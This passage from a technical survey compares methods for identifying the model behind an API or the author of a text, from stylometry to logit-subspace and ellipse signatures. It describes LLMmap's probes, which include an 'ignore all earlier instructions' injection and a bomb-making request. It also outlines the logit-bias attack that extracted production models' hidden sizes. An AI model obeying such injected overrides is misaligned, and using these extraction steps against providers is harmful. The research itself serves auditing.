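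*FDLLM* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the harder case, in which the classifier had trained only on unaltered answers. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on English and Chinese texts from 20 models. It identified the source of 96.6% of ordinary test texts, compared with 5% for random guessing. Another run in the same paper, on the full training set, reached 90.4%.

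After GPT-4.1 polished the texts, the classifier named the wrong model for 30% of the English ones and 25% of the Chinese ones. For translated texts, the error rate was 67% or 52%, depending on the language, even though the classifier had been trained on both languages. Replacing three rare words with synonyms caused errors in only 3% to 5% of cases. These results aren't directly comparable with those of Sun and colleagues, because Fu and colleagues had four times as many candidate models, some of them closely related. But much of the difference probably comes from whether the classifier had been trained on rewritten texts.

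### Close relatives

McGovern and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish one model's writing from human writing, then tested them on text from other models. The share of machine-written texts that the classifiers caught fell by only 0.01 for models of the same family, even on new subjects, but by 0.62 for models of other families. Much of what the classifiers detected was therefore common to a family, which makes it hard to tell models in the same family apart.

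Modarres and colleagues measured this by asking which of two related models had written a text, so random guessing would be right half the time. In some pairs, developers had trained the smaller model (the student) to imitate the larger one (the teacher).

| Pair | Accuracy, all four types of feature |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B | 61.4% |
| Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B | 62.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash and its version 0731 | 66.7% |
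| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | 72.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and its student, Minitron 4B | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B and its student, Gemma 2 2B | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 79.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.9% |
| Mistral Small 3 and Mistral Small 3.2 | 94.4% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B and its student, Minitron 8B | 99.6% |

Accuracy at telling two Llama models apart was between 61% and 72% for all six pairs. After paraphrasing and the removal of surface features, it dropped to between 55% and 60%, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. The student models were mostly easier to tell from their teachers than the Llama models were from each other, so a shared origin does not guarantee a similar style.

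A classifier with 61% accuracy provides weak evidence about one text, but a customer with many replies from an endpoint can combine the results. If the errors were independent and equally common for both models, a majority vote over 101 texts would be right about 99% of the time. Some prompts probably mislead the classifier repeatedly, so the real gain would be smaller.

Sun and colleagues' classifier had the same difficulty with four sizes of Qwen2.5, identifying the correct one 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. But it distinguished the base and instruct versions of the 7B model 96.8% of the time. Training after the base stage evidently changes style a great deal.

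Another of their experiments suggests that the training texts cause these differences in style. When they fine-tuned Llama and Gemma base models on the same ChatGPT conversations, the classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. They then fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen base model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and the classifier told the copies apart with 98.9% accuracy. A text's style may therefore reveal whose outputs a model was trained on and mislead an investigator about which model wrote the text.

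Light fine-tuning leaves weaker traces. Modarres and colleagues adapted Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to mathematics with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and applied the change at different strengths. Word features distinguished the adapted copies from the original about 60% of the time for Llama and 70% for Qwen, averaged over the strengths. Llama copies at neighbouring strengths were almost indistinguishable from each other.

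### New prompts, tasks and languages

A classifier that works on one collection of prompts may do worse on another. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on each of four collections and tested them on the other three, and accuracy for the four instruct models never fell below 88.3%. Modarres and colleagues trained on three collections and tested on the fourth, and accuracy averaged 75.5%, about six points lower than with mixed prompts.

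FDLLM transferred much less well. Its training prompts combined randomly chosen words, and its accuracy was only 50.3% on answers to Quora questions. When Fu and colleagues trained it on the Quora answers and tested it on the original data, its average F1 was 19.4%. They attribute part of the difficulty to popular questions, which different models answer similarly.

How much freedom the task leaves matters more than the choice of collection. In one collection, Modarres and colleagues had 40 prompts for each of five tasks, and they tested a classifier that had trained on the other three collections:

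| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Argument or advice | 95.3% |
| Creative writing | 87.8% |
| Explanation | 84.7% |
| Combining supplied notes | 39.4% |
| Rewriting a supplied passage | 35.9% |

A teacher will find it harder to identify the model if a student drafted the essay and asked a model to improve it, because much of the wording then comes from the student. Accuracy also varied widely between models. On rewritten passages, the classifier identified Claude Haiku 4.5 in 75% of cases, but GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 32B in only 12.5%.

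Models can also be told apart in other languages. With the combined features, accuracy was 86.4% in Persian and 83.6% in Mandarin Chinese when the training and test texts were in the same language. When the languages differed, average accuracy was only 33.4%, even without the word features, which cannot transfer between languages. Centred embeddings raised it to 53.0%.

### How much text is enough

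Sun and colleagues reached about 50% accuracy for the chat and instruct models from the first token alone, because models favour different opening words. Accuracy levelled off after about 256 tokens. Asking the instruct models for a single paragraph of at most 100 words reduced accuracy only from 96.3% to 93.0%. A short reply can therefore be enough to identify a model if the text is unaltered, the candidates are few and different, and there is plenty of training data. However, a person passing a text off as their own would delete openings such as "Certainly!" first.

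Identifying a model takes much more text after its replies have been rewritten. When Modarres and colleagues cut their paraphrased, stripped texts to 50 words, accuracy among the eight families was about 22% for excerpts from the beginning or middle and 27% for excerpts from the end, compared with about 50% for the full text. They used only replies of at least 400 words in this test, so the results differ slightly from those for the whole collection.

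### Why 97% and 81%

The two headline figures differ more than the evidence behind them does. Sun and colleagues chose among five models, while Modarres and colleagues chose among eight, which leaves more room for error. One study also used 10,000 training texts per model, and the other used about 640.

The classifier accounts for much of the gap. On text without punctuation or formatting, Sun and colleagues reached 95.1% by training the embedding model itself, while logistic regression on TF-IDF scores reached 85.5%. The closest comparison from Modarres and colleagues is the 80.1% for word features, only about five points below the TF-IDF result despite the longer list and smaller training set. They also tried a small neural network on their combined features, which gained less than one point over logistic regression. The advantage therefore seems to come from adapting the embedding to the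 task.

The prompts probably contributed as well. Of the 799 that Modarres and colleagues used, 80 were requests to rewrite text or combine supplied notes. If accuracy on those 80 was as low as in the table of tasks, accuracy on the rest would average about 86%.

Length is a less likely explanation, since Sun and colleagues read at most 512 tokens while Modarres and colleagues used whole replies. The choice of models could have made identification easier or harder. Qiu and colleagues found that newer models have more distinctive habits, but the eight families include two from Google, Gemma and Gemini, which may resemble each other. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so we don't know how much each one contributed.

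### When the source may be missing from the list

*Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), a study of books written by language models, notes that most attribution research assumes a closed list of candidate models, but in practice there often isn't one. When Sun and colleagues trained their classifier without Grok and then gave it Grok's answers, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT.

An investigator who knows which model is missing can add it with little data and training. Fu and colleagues extended FDLLM to four new models using a small number of labelled texts from each and under 20 minutes of training per model on one graphics card. FDLLM then identified the new models' texts 95.6% of the time on average. This doesn't help with a model that the investigator has never heard of or cannot query.

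The strongest recent models can identify at least some sources without the list or the special training. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave them short stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies and asked which model had written each one. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For the other eight companies, they were right at most 35% of the time.

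These errors also make the correct answers less trustworthy. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was usually mistaken for Claude, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT. Desai and colleagues think the cause may be training on Claude and GPT outputs. Suppose the judge is given 100 texts from Claude and 100 from Kimi K3. If it attributes 98 of the Claude texts and 51 of the Kimi K3 texts to Anthropic, about a third of its "Anthropic" answers are wrong.

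## Identification from the meaning of free-text replies

An investigator who can question an endpoint can use its replies to many questions instead of a single text. They first put a set of questions to every candidate model, convert each reply into an embedding, and store the results. They then ask the unknown endpoint the same questions, embed its replies, and look for the candidate whose stored embeddings are closest.

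This kind of plain matching is weak because the embedding depends mostly on the question, and a hidden system prompt can change it further. A useful method has to separate the model's effect on the reply from other influences.

### How LLMmap chose its questions

In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) try to identify the model inside an application, such as a shop's chatbot, whose system prompt and sampling settings are unknown. The name comes from Nmap, a security tool that identifies a remote computer's operating system by how it responds to unusual network packets.

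A good question has to meet two conditions. Different models should give replies that are far apart, and one model should give similar replies under any system prompt or sampling setting. If $v(q)$ is model $v$'s reply to question $q$, $s$ and $s'$ are two configurations, and $d$ is the distance between two replies, the investigator wants a question that makes the first of these averages large and the second small:

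$$\mathbb{E}_{v,v'}\big[d(v(q),\,v'(q))\big] \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\big[d(s(v(q)),\,s'(v(q)))\big]$$

The researchers collected about 50 promising questions, some of them written by GPT-4, and reduced them to eight with a greedy search. At each step, the search retrained the classifier with each remaining question added in turn, and kept the question that raised accuracy most. This method can select a question that is weak by itself if it separates two models that the other questions don't distinguish well.

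Four of the final eight ask who created the model, which model it is, how large its training set is and when its data ends. The other four are a request for bomb-making instructions, a true-or-false question about climate change, a question about whether 9/11 was real, and a greeting that mixes French, English and Spanish. Most chat models refuse the bomb request, but they word the refusal differently.

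A false answer about a model's name can still identify the model if the model gives that answer consistently. Phi-3-mini gave its name as GPT-4, for example, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly gave its name as Phi. To keep such answers stable, the researchers wrapped three of the questions in a prompt injection, a string of stray brackets followed by an order to ignore all earlier instructions. This raised accuracy by 4% for the question about the model's creator.

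### How the classifier learns to ignore the configuration

An off-the-shelf embedding model turns each question and each reply into 1,024 numbers. LLMmap joins the two lists, and a trained layer compresses them to 384 numbers. A small neural network then combines the eight question-and-reply pairs, in any order, and gives a probability for each candidate model. Because the classifier's input includes the question as well as the reply, it can still work when an investigator rephrases a question to get past a filter. It can presumably also learn that refusing a question about training data helps identify a model much more than refusing the bomb request does.

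The classifier tolerates different system prompts because of its training examples. The researchers simulated 75 applications for each model, each with a random system prompt and a random temperature between 0 and 1. About a fifth of the configurations also supplied retrieved documents or told the model to reason step by step. All 75 applications of a model had the same label, so the classifier could do well only by relying on features that survived the changes. The researchers tested it on system prompts and templates that were absent from the training data.

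### LLMmap's results, then and since

With eight questions, LLMmap identified the right model 95.3% of the time among 42 versions, compared with 2.4% for random guessing. Three questions were enough for 90%. Accuracy was lowest for Llama 3 70B Instruct, at about 85%, mainly because the classifier confused it with close relatives such as Smaug, a fine-tuned copy. Thirty everyday requests drawn at random from a public collection also reached 90%, so the unusual questions made the method more efficient but were not essential.

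This classifier needs retraining whenever somebody adds a model to the list. LLMmap therefore has a second mode, in which the network learns to give similar outputs for sets of replies from the same model and different outputs for sets from different models. The investigator averages the network's outputs for a model into a signature, stores it, and compares new signatures with it by cosine similarity. Accuracy was 91.1% for models included in the network's training and 81.3% for models left out.

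Pasquini and colleagues call this mode "open-set", but the database contained the correct model in both tests. They tested the harder case, where the correct model is missing, with a separate classifier that judged only whether a model was in the database. The classifier was right 82.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

LLMmap has done much worse on newer models. *AdaptPrint* reports a test of it on 12 models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemma 4 31B, each run under 18 system prompts. LLMmap ranked the right model first among 27 candidates in 36.6% of cases. This rose to 57.4% when the researchers gave it references collected under the other system prompts, but they also cut the list to 12 candidates.

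It is probably fairer to compare these figures with the 81.3%, since both tests matched replies against stored references. The remaining gap could be partly because references collected under one neutral system prompt are a poor guide to a model's replies under a very different one, and some of the new system prompts were about ten times as long as those taken from LLMmap. The network may also have learned distinctions between the models of 2024 that matter less now.

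Other recent evaluations also gave poor results, though on tasks for which LLMmap was not designed. *Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026) used it to identify the parent of a derived model, and it ranked the right parent first in 5 of 22 cases, with about 19 candidates in each. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for checking whether a reseller serves the model it advertises, and marked LLMmap as failing on both accuracy and robustness. All of these low scores come from papers that propose a competing method, so the researchers had little reason to tune LLMmap. Still, the 95% accuracy was measured on 42 models from 2024, with a classifier trained on each of them, and an auditor shouldn't expect it elsewhere.

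The fixed questions are also easy to spot. In *AdaptPrint*'s tests, one safety filter flagged three of the eight questions as prompt injections, and another flagged four as attempts to bypass safety training. A filter for irrelevant requests rejected 133 of 144 attempts to ask the questions across the 18 simulated services. Fang and colleagues point out that a dishonest reseller could forward recognisable questions to the genuine model instead of rejecting them. Pasquini and colleagues had already found that an application could cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half by replacing refusals and answers that named the model. Switching to other kinds of question recovered most of the lost accuracy.

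### LLM DNA: many ordinary prompts

In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) represent a model by its replies to 600 ordinary prompts, 100 from each of six public test collections. The model answers each prompt once. The researchers embed each reply as a list of numbers and join the 600 lists end to end, always in the same order.

Joining the lists keeps information that an average would lose. Suppose model A's replies to two prompts have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and model B's have (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both models average (0.5, 0.5), although they disagree on both prompts. The joined lists are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which are a distance of 2 apart. In general, the squared distance between two models is a sum over the prompts $x_j$:

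$$d^2(A,B) = \sum_{j=1}^{600} \lVert e_A(x_j) - e_B(x_j) \rVert^2$$

Every term compares two replies to the same prompt, so much of the shared subject matter cancels out. Modarres and colleagues got a similar benefit by subtracting each prompt's average embedding.

The joined list can contain over two million numbers. Wu and colleagues compress it to 128 by multiplying it by a matrix of random numbers. This works because of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a mathematical result which guarantees that such a projection can nearly preserve the distances between a finite set of points. The length required grows only with the logarithm of the number of models:

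$$L = O\!\left(\frac{\log K}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the length of the compressed list, $K$ the number of models, and $\varepsilon$ the distortion the user will accept. The lemma shows that compression changes the distances only slightly, but it does not guarantee that the original distances distinguish the models.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the compressed lists can be used to tell if two models are related. They took 83 pairs of models that the model-sharing site Hugging Face records as related, added 83 random pairs, and trained a classifier on four-fifths of the pairs. It classified the remaining pairs correctly 92% to 93% of the time, with an AUC between 0.979 and 0.992 depending on the embedding model. Guessing that two models are related whenever they come from the same organisation was right 59% of the time.

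Random pairs of models are easy to reject because the two models usually have little in common. When the test included only models that share Qwen's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, accuracy fell to 83–87%. The choice of prompts mattered little. Strings of 100 random words worked at least as well as the test questions, perhaps because models differ so much in how they handle nonsense.

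These results concern whether two models are related, so they don't show that the method can tell which checkpoint produced a set of replies. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on ten mathematics examples moved its compressed list by 0.69, and fine-tuning it on 10,000 moved it by 0.80. Some of the 0.69 may be sampling noise, since the models replied at temperature 0.7. A reseller's customer could use LLM DNA to narrow the source down to a family, but would need to know how large the noise is before treating a small distance as proof of a match.

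Some of the family links are doubtful too. Wu and colleagues list pairs that their classifier labeled as related but Hugging Face does not list as related, and suggest that many of them reflect gaps in the site's records. That is plausible for the pair of Qwen models on their list, but much less so for Falcon 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, another listed pair, which come from different developers.

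### AdaptPrint: starting from the endpoint's own reply

The questions in AdaptPrint are meant to steer a free-text reply along one stable line of explanation. A request for a romantic poem is too open because one model can write many different poems, and a question about who won a particular Nobel Prize is too closed because most models give the same answer. A suitable question might require a shopping assistant to choose between two products for a customer with stated preferences and constraints. The reply has to resolve the same trade-offs each time, but the wording and emphasis are left to the model.

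Another language model writes questions to suit the service, so a medical assistant receives medical questions. The filter for irrelevant requests, which had blocked most of LLMmap's questions, blocked only 3 of these 54.

AdaptPrint then compares the endpoint with the candidates in three ways:

- Direct probing gives every candidate the original question and compares its reply with the endpoint's.
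- Continuation probing shows the candidates the first part of the endpoint's reply, asks them to continue it, and compares their text with what the endpoint actually wrote next.
- Follow-up probing asks a further question about the reply. The endpoint and the candidates all see the first question and the endpoint's reply before they answer.

Continuation and follow-up probing reduce the effect of a hidden system prompt. If the prompt makes the endpoint's reply formal and cautious, a candidate model that continues the reply adopts some of that manner without seeing the prompt. In an initial test on four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, each model generally assigned a higher probability to its own replies than to those of the other three.

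Where a continuation starts also matters. AdaptPrint uses a small local model to find positions where the next token is fairly certain, ignoring the first and last quarters of the reply. It tries three such positions and keeps the two best scores for each candidate.

Meaning supplies only half of each score. The other half is the overlap in short sequences of text:

$$\text{score}(a,b) = \frac{1}{2}\cos(a,b) + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{|G(a)\cap G(b)|}{|G(a)\cup G(b)|}$$

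$G(a)$ is the set of sequences that occur in reply $a$. The cosine term uses the replies' embeddings. Accuracy was lower with either the sequences or the embeddings alone, so AdaptPrint's success depends partly on the replies' wording.

The table shows how often each method ranked the right model first. ZeroPrint, the method from *Reading Between the Lines*, compares how models' replies change when the question changes. In the first column, all the references came from one neutral system prompt. In the second column, LLMmap and ZeroPrint also had references from other system prompts, and all the methods chose among fewer candidates.

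| Method | 27 candidates | 12 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 36.6% | 57.4% |
| ZeroPrint | 48.1% | 78.2% |
| AdaptPrint, one question | 56.0–65.7% | 72.2–78.7% |
| AdaptPrint, two questions | 75.5% | 85.6% |
| AdaptPrint, three questions | 80.6% | 87.0% |

With three questions, AdaptPrint put the right model among its top five guesses 92.1% of the time. Its lead over ZeroPrint shrinks from 32.5 points in the first column to 8.8 in the second. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from handling unfamiliar system prompts better, which matters most when an investigator cannot collect references under similar instructions.

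Most of the errors for one model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, came from the length of its replies. If two replies contain 100 sequences each and share 50, their overlap is 50/150, or 33%. If one reply grows to 300 sequences and still shares 50, the overlap falls to 50/350, or 14%. A measure that ignored the extra length identified MiMo in 13 of 18 cases, but it reduced accuracy across all the models to 32.4%.

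AdaptPrint can also reject every candidate. It accepts the leading candidate only if its score exceeds the runner-up's by a set margin. A larger margin rejects more unknown models but also more correct identifications, and the researchers found that a margin of about 0.01 gave a reasonable balance.

*AdaptPrint* reports tests on two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each at six sampling settings. The method ranked the original Llama 3.1 8B first in 8 of the 12 cases. This is a good result for tracing a model's origin, but a customer who had paid for the original would not learn that the provider was serving a fine-tuned copy.

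The method costs only about $0.044 per endpoint for three questions. It assumes that the same model answers each question and its follow-up, which may not be true if a service routes every request separately.

### When the instructions explain the similarity

Similar replies can also come from similar instructions. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses reply embeddings to test whether someone has copied a company's system prompt. The procedure looks much like model identification, but its purpose is to recognise the instructions, even when the copy runs on another model.

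The owner of a prompt sends a set of questions to the original service, collects three replies to each, and averages their embeddings. The owner then does the same with the suspected copy. Two services can give similar replies merely because they answer the same question, so Chen and colleagues subtract a baseline:

$$\delta_k = \cos(\mu_k,\,\mu_k^{\text{suspect}}) - \cos(\mu_k,\,\mu_k^{\text{unrelated}})$$

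Here $\mu_k$ is the original service's average embedding for question $k$. The unrelated prompt covers the same broad field but sets a different task. A positive value suggests copying. The researchers collected 288,000 replies from Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus to questions from eight public test collections.

The choice of system prompt explained 24.4% of the variance in the outputs, averaged over seven of the collections. It explained 42.9% for mathematics word problems, where instructions can change how a model sets out its working, but only 1.7% for the general-knowledge questions in the MMLU collection, where most answers are fixed. The questions and random sampling, as well as the model, contribute to the remaining variance. These percentages would also change if the prompts were more similar or more varied.

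Detection had an average AUC of 0.876 when the original and the copy ran on the same model, and 0.725 when they ran on different models. The drop suggests how much a change of model interferes with detection, as the system prompt does for LLMmap. In one test, the owner's service ran on Claude, the copy ran on GPT, and both judged whether film reviews were positive. The AUC was 0.239, well below the 0.5 expected by chance, so the unrelated prompt usually looked more like the original than the copy did.

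A change of style can hide a copied prompt when replies are short. Chen and colleagues ran both services on Claude and added a sentence to the copied prompt that asked for a formal academic tone. The AUC fell from 0.978 to 0.547, almost to chance, on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, but barely changed on MMLU, from 0.855 to 0.863. Short replies contain little besides style for the embedding to capture. Rewriting the whole prompt while keeping its function harmed detection far less, and the AUC never fell below 0.889.

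A high similarity score therefore has at least three possible explanations: the question, the instructions and the model. If a suspect service's replies have a cosine similarity of 0.86 to stored replies from model A, but model B scores 0.85 under the same system prompt, the higher score is hardly evidence for A. The comparison has to vary the model while keeping the question and instructions fixed, which reverses the control that Chen and colleagues used.

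A reseller's customer can usually send the same system prompt to the suspect endpoint and to trusted deployments of several models. This is harder with a finished application because its system prompt is hidden. An investigator can then collect reference replies under many system prompts, as LLMmap does, or build on the application's own replies, as AdaptPrint does.

Another method compares changes in the replies. ZeroPrint alters a question slightly and measures how the reply's embedding changes. *SetPrint* (2026) also compares two models by how they respond to the same altered questions, and it did better than the other training-free methods tested on LeaFBench, a benchmark for model fingerprinting. If the instructions affect the replies to the original and altered questions in the same way, their effect cancels out in the difference. The cancellation is probably incomplete, because instructions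 can also change how a model responds to the alteration. In the AdaptPrint tests, ZeroPrint did much better when it had references from other system prompts and fewer candidates.

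## Identification from logits and token probabilities

A free-text reply is one random draw, and a hidden system prompt can change it. Log-probabilities show the model more directly because they describe the distribution the server draws from. The model's last layer also constrains them in the same way for every prompt. An investigator with enough log-probabilities from a single position in a reply can therefore recognise the model without knowing the prompt.

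### Why the last layer identifies a model

At each step, a language model condenses the text so far into a hidden vector $h$ of $d$ numbers. The last layer multiplies it by a matrix $W$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is the list of logits, which is also a weighted sum of the columns of $W$:

$$\ell = Wh = h_1 w_1 + h_2 w_2 + \dots + h_d w_d$$

The prompt affects the weights $h_1, \dots, h_d$ but not the columns $w_1, \dots, w_d$, so all the model's logit vectors lie in one $d$-dimensional subspace, a flat slice of the space of all possible logit vectors. The full space has one dimension for each token in the vocabulary, which is usually far more than $d$. Google's first Gemma model, for example, has a $d$ of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

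Suppose model A has four tokens, a $d$ of 1 and the matrix (0, 1, 2, 3). Its hidden vector is a single number, so its logits are (0, $h$, 2$h$, 3$h$), which are evenly spaced whatever the prompt. Log-probabilities are the logits minus a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one:

$$\log p_i = \ell_i - \log \sum_j e^{\ell_j}$$

Subtracting the same number from all four logits leaves the gaps between them unchanged. At $h$ = 1 that number is 3.44, and the log-probabilities are −3.44, −2.44, −1.44 and −0.44.

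Model B has the matrix (0, 1, 4, 9), so the gaps between its neighbouring log-probabilities are $h$, $3h$ and $5h$. It can't produce model A's list, because the first gap would require $h = 1$ and the second $h = 1/3$. The closest list that fits model B's pattern is 0.64 away in straight-line distance. Rounding four values to two decimals moves a list by at most 0.01.

If $h$ = 0, both models give every token a probability of 25%, so a uniform output is no evidence for one over the other.

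The constant adds one direction to the space of possible outputs, the direction in which all values rise or fall together. Log-probabilities therefore lie in a space of $d + 1$ dimensions. An investigator can remove the extra direction by subtracting the average from every value, which turns model A's list into (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5). Subtracting the average from the logits produces the same list, so it doesn't matter that APIs return log-probabilities instead.

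### How researchers used this in 2024

One complete list of log-probabilities can distinguish even neighbouring checkpoints of the same model. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) tested this on Pythia 70M, a small open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. An output from the checkpoint at step 120,000 fitted that checkpoint's subspace but not those of the checkpoints before and after it. Classifiers that use only generated text often have trouble distinguishing models that differ much more than these checkpoints do.

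The difficulty was getting a complete list, because commercial APIs returned only a few likely tokens. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, got round this with logit bias, the setting that let callers raise a chosen token's score. If an API returned the top five tokens, they added a large bias $B$ to four tokens, which pushed them into the list beside the usual favourite, $r$. The relative logit of each chosen token $i$ then follows from the biased probabilities $p'$:

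$$\ell_i - \ell_r = \log p'_i - \log p'_r - B$$

Repeating this with four new tokens each time recovers the whole list. For a vocabulary of 100,000, that takes 25,000 requests for one position in one reply.

Carlini and colleagues collected such lists until each new one was a linear combination of earlier ones. The number of linearly independent lists is the hidden size, $d$. For under $20, they recovered the hidden sizes of OpenAI's small models ada and babbage, along with their last layers up to a linear transformation. They also found the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. Finlayson and colleagues independently estimated that GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden size was at most about 4,650 and guessed that it was 4,096, a power of two.

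Yang and Wu (2024), in *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, turned the subspace into a test of ownership. They kept the last layer of Gemma as a reference and measured how far a suspect model's output $s$ lay from the nearest point in Gemma's subspace:

$$\text{distance} = \min_x \lVert s - Wx \rVert$$

The distance is never exactly zero, because computers round numbers, so the test accepts any distance below a small threshold. Gemma's own outputs were 0.00008 away on average, while those of a later version, which Yang and Wu call Gemma-2, were about 550,000 away.

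Fine-tuning only Gemma's attention layers, which are in the middle of the model, with LoRA left the distance near 0.0001. Fine-tuning the last layer with LoRA raised it to about 700,000, higher than for the later version of Gemma. The distance therefore shows whether two models share a last layer, but not how closely they are related.

A second test can still reveal the relationship by counting the dimensions that a model's outputs add to the original subspace. LoRA adds a matrix of low rank $r$ to $W$, so the new outputs need at most $r$ dimensions beyond the old ones. Yang and Wu used ranks of 16, 32 and 64, and found that 300 outputs from the models with a changed last layer added only 11 to 22 dimensions to Gemma's subspace. The same number of outputs from Gemma-2 added 300 dimensions, the maximum.

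A match doesn't prove that a model is unchanged, because a reseller could fine-tune the middle layers, leave the last layer alone and still pass the subspace test. Finlayson and colleagues suggest using the subspace to diagnose updates. If the logits change but the subspace doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or fine-tuned part of the model. A failed test doesn't prove that the model is unrelated, because a provider who wants to avoid recognition can alter the last layer slightly.

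### What APIs return now

OpenAI and Google restricted their APIs after Carlini and colleagues reported the attack. The subspace test doesn't work when an API returns only a short list of log-probabilities. The test has $d$ + 1 adjustable quantities, which can generally fit any $d$ + 1 log-probabilities, so it needs at least $d$ + 2 values from the same position, or 4,098 for a model with a hidden size of 4,096. Endpoints that return log-probabilities at all usually give between 5 and 20.

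OpenAI's newer models can return even fewer candidate tokens. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer got five candidates per position from GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.2 gave an error when asked for two or more. GPT-5.4 gave the same error at first and later returned 20, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. Another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 returned an empty list when the caller required a fixed answer format, even with reasoning turned off.

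Older models return more token probabilities, but OpenAI is retiring some of them. In the thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a developer posted a working request for 20 candidate tokens from GPT-4.1 nano, which OpenAI later said it would shut down on 23 October 2026. The subspace test is therefore mainly useful to people who run the server themselves or can get complete outputs from whoever does.

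### The ellipse signature

A further constraint comes from the step just before the last layer. Nearly all current models normalise the hidden vector there, which in the simplest case means dividing it by its own length. The normalised vectors all have length 1, so they lie on the surface of a sphere. The model then stretches each coordinate by a learned amount, may add a learned shift, and multiplies by $W$. With $\hat{x}$ for the normalised vector, $\gamma$ for the stretch and $\beta$ for the shift, the logits are

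$$\ell = W(\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. Stretching a circle gives an ellipse, and these steps likewise turn the sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse.

In the four-token example, normalisation would leave only two possible values, $h$ = 1 and $h$ = −1. Model A could then produce only its list of −3.44, −2.44, −1.44 and −0.44, or the same list in reverse. Neither model could produce the uniform output that fitted both subspaces.

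In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2026) used the ellipse to identify models. They checked each output by undoing the shift and the stretch and testing whether the resulting vector had length 1. The outputs came from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and two successive checkpoints of Olmo 2 7B. Before the test, they adjusted each model's outputs to fit the other models' subspaces, to forge the subspace signature. The distance to the true source's ellipse was still the smallest by several orders of magnitude, even between the two Olmo checkpoints.

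The subspace is easy to forge because any mixture of a model's outputs also lies in it. This doesn't work for an ellipse. Take a circle of radius 1 that a model stretches threefold in one direction, so that its outputs satisfy

$$\frac{x^2}{9} + y^2 = 1$$

The points (3, 0) and (0, 1) are both on this ellipse. Their midpoint, (1.5, 0.5), is in the same plane, but the left side of the equation is only 0.5 there, so the point is inside the ellipse and fails the test. As far as Finlayson and colleagues know, a forger has to work out the whole ellipse before producing new points on it.

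Recovering the ellipse takes a lot of data. An ellipse in $d$ dimensions has $d(d+3)/2$ unknown coefficients, and each output supplies one equation for them. Five outputs are enough in two dimensions, but a hidden size of 4,096 requires about 8.4 million. If the API reveals only a few log-probabilities per request, the number of requests needed for each output also grows with $d$. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost at about $1,000 for the small model babbage-002 and over $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For a model the size of Llama 3 70B, at GPT-4 Turbo's prices, the cost would exceed $16 million.

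Computation time is an even bigger obstacle. Known methods for fitting an ellipse take time proportional to $d^6$, where $d$ is the hidden size, so doubling the hidden size multiplies the time by 64. The researchers recovered the ellipse of a model with one million parameters and a hidden size of 64. They then timed their software on ellipses of up to 256 dimensions, using 64 processors. From these timings, they estimated that babbage-002 would take about 4 years and Llama 3 70B about 16,000 years.

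They warn that such extrapolations are only rough, and they have not proved that a faster method is impossible. The difficulty grows as a power of $d$, a much weaker guarantee than cryptographers normally require. A forger could also reuse genuine outputs, choosing saved lists whose most likely tokens form the desired sentence. A checker might catch this by testing whether each list fits the text before it, since log-probabilities contain a lot of information about the prompt.

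Forgery is hard only when the weights are secret, because anyone can calculate the ellipse of an open-weight model. But checking an output also requires the ellipse, so a closed model's developer would have to share it with someone. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a law requiring developers to give it to a trusted third party, who could then settle disputes over whether a model had produced a harmful output. A reseller's customer has neither the ellipse nor the complete lists, so they can't currently use this method.

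Changes to the model or its settings affect the ellipse in different ways:

- Fine-tuning changes the ellipse if it alters $W$, $\gamma$ or $\beta$. Fine-tuning only the earlier layers leaves it intact.
- Quantization should usually have no effect, because developers rarely quantize the last layer. The test would therefore miss a common way of cutting costs.
- A fixed temperature scales the whole ellipse, so the outputs miss the original by a constant factor and remain recognisable.
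- A short list of top tokens gives only a partial view, like the shadow of a hollow ball, which is a filled disc. A point outside the shadow rules the model out, but a point inside it doesn't confirm a match.

### Comparing the likely next tokens

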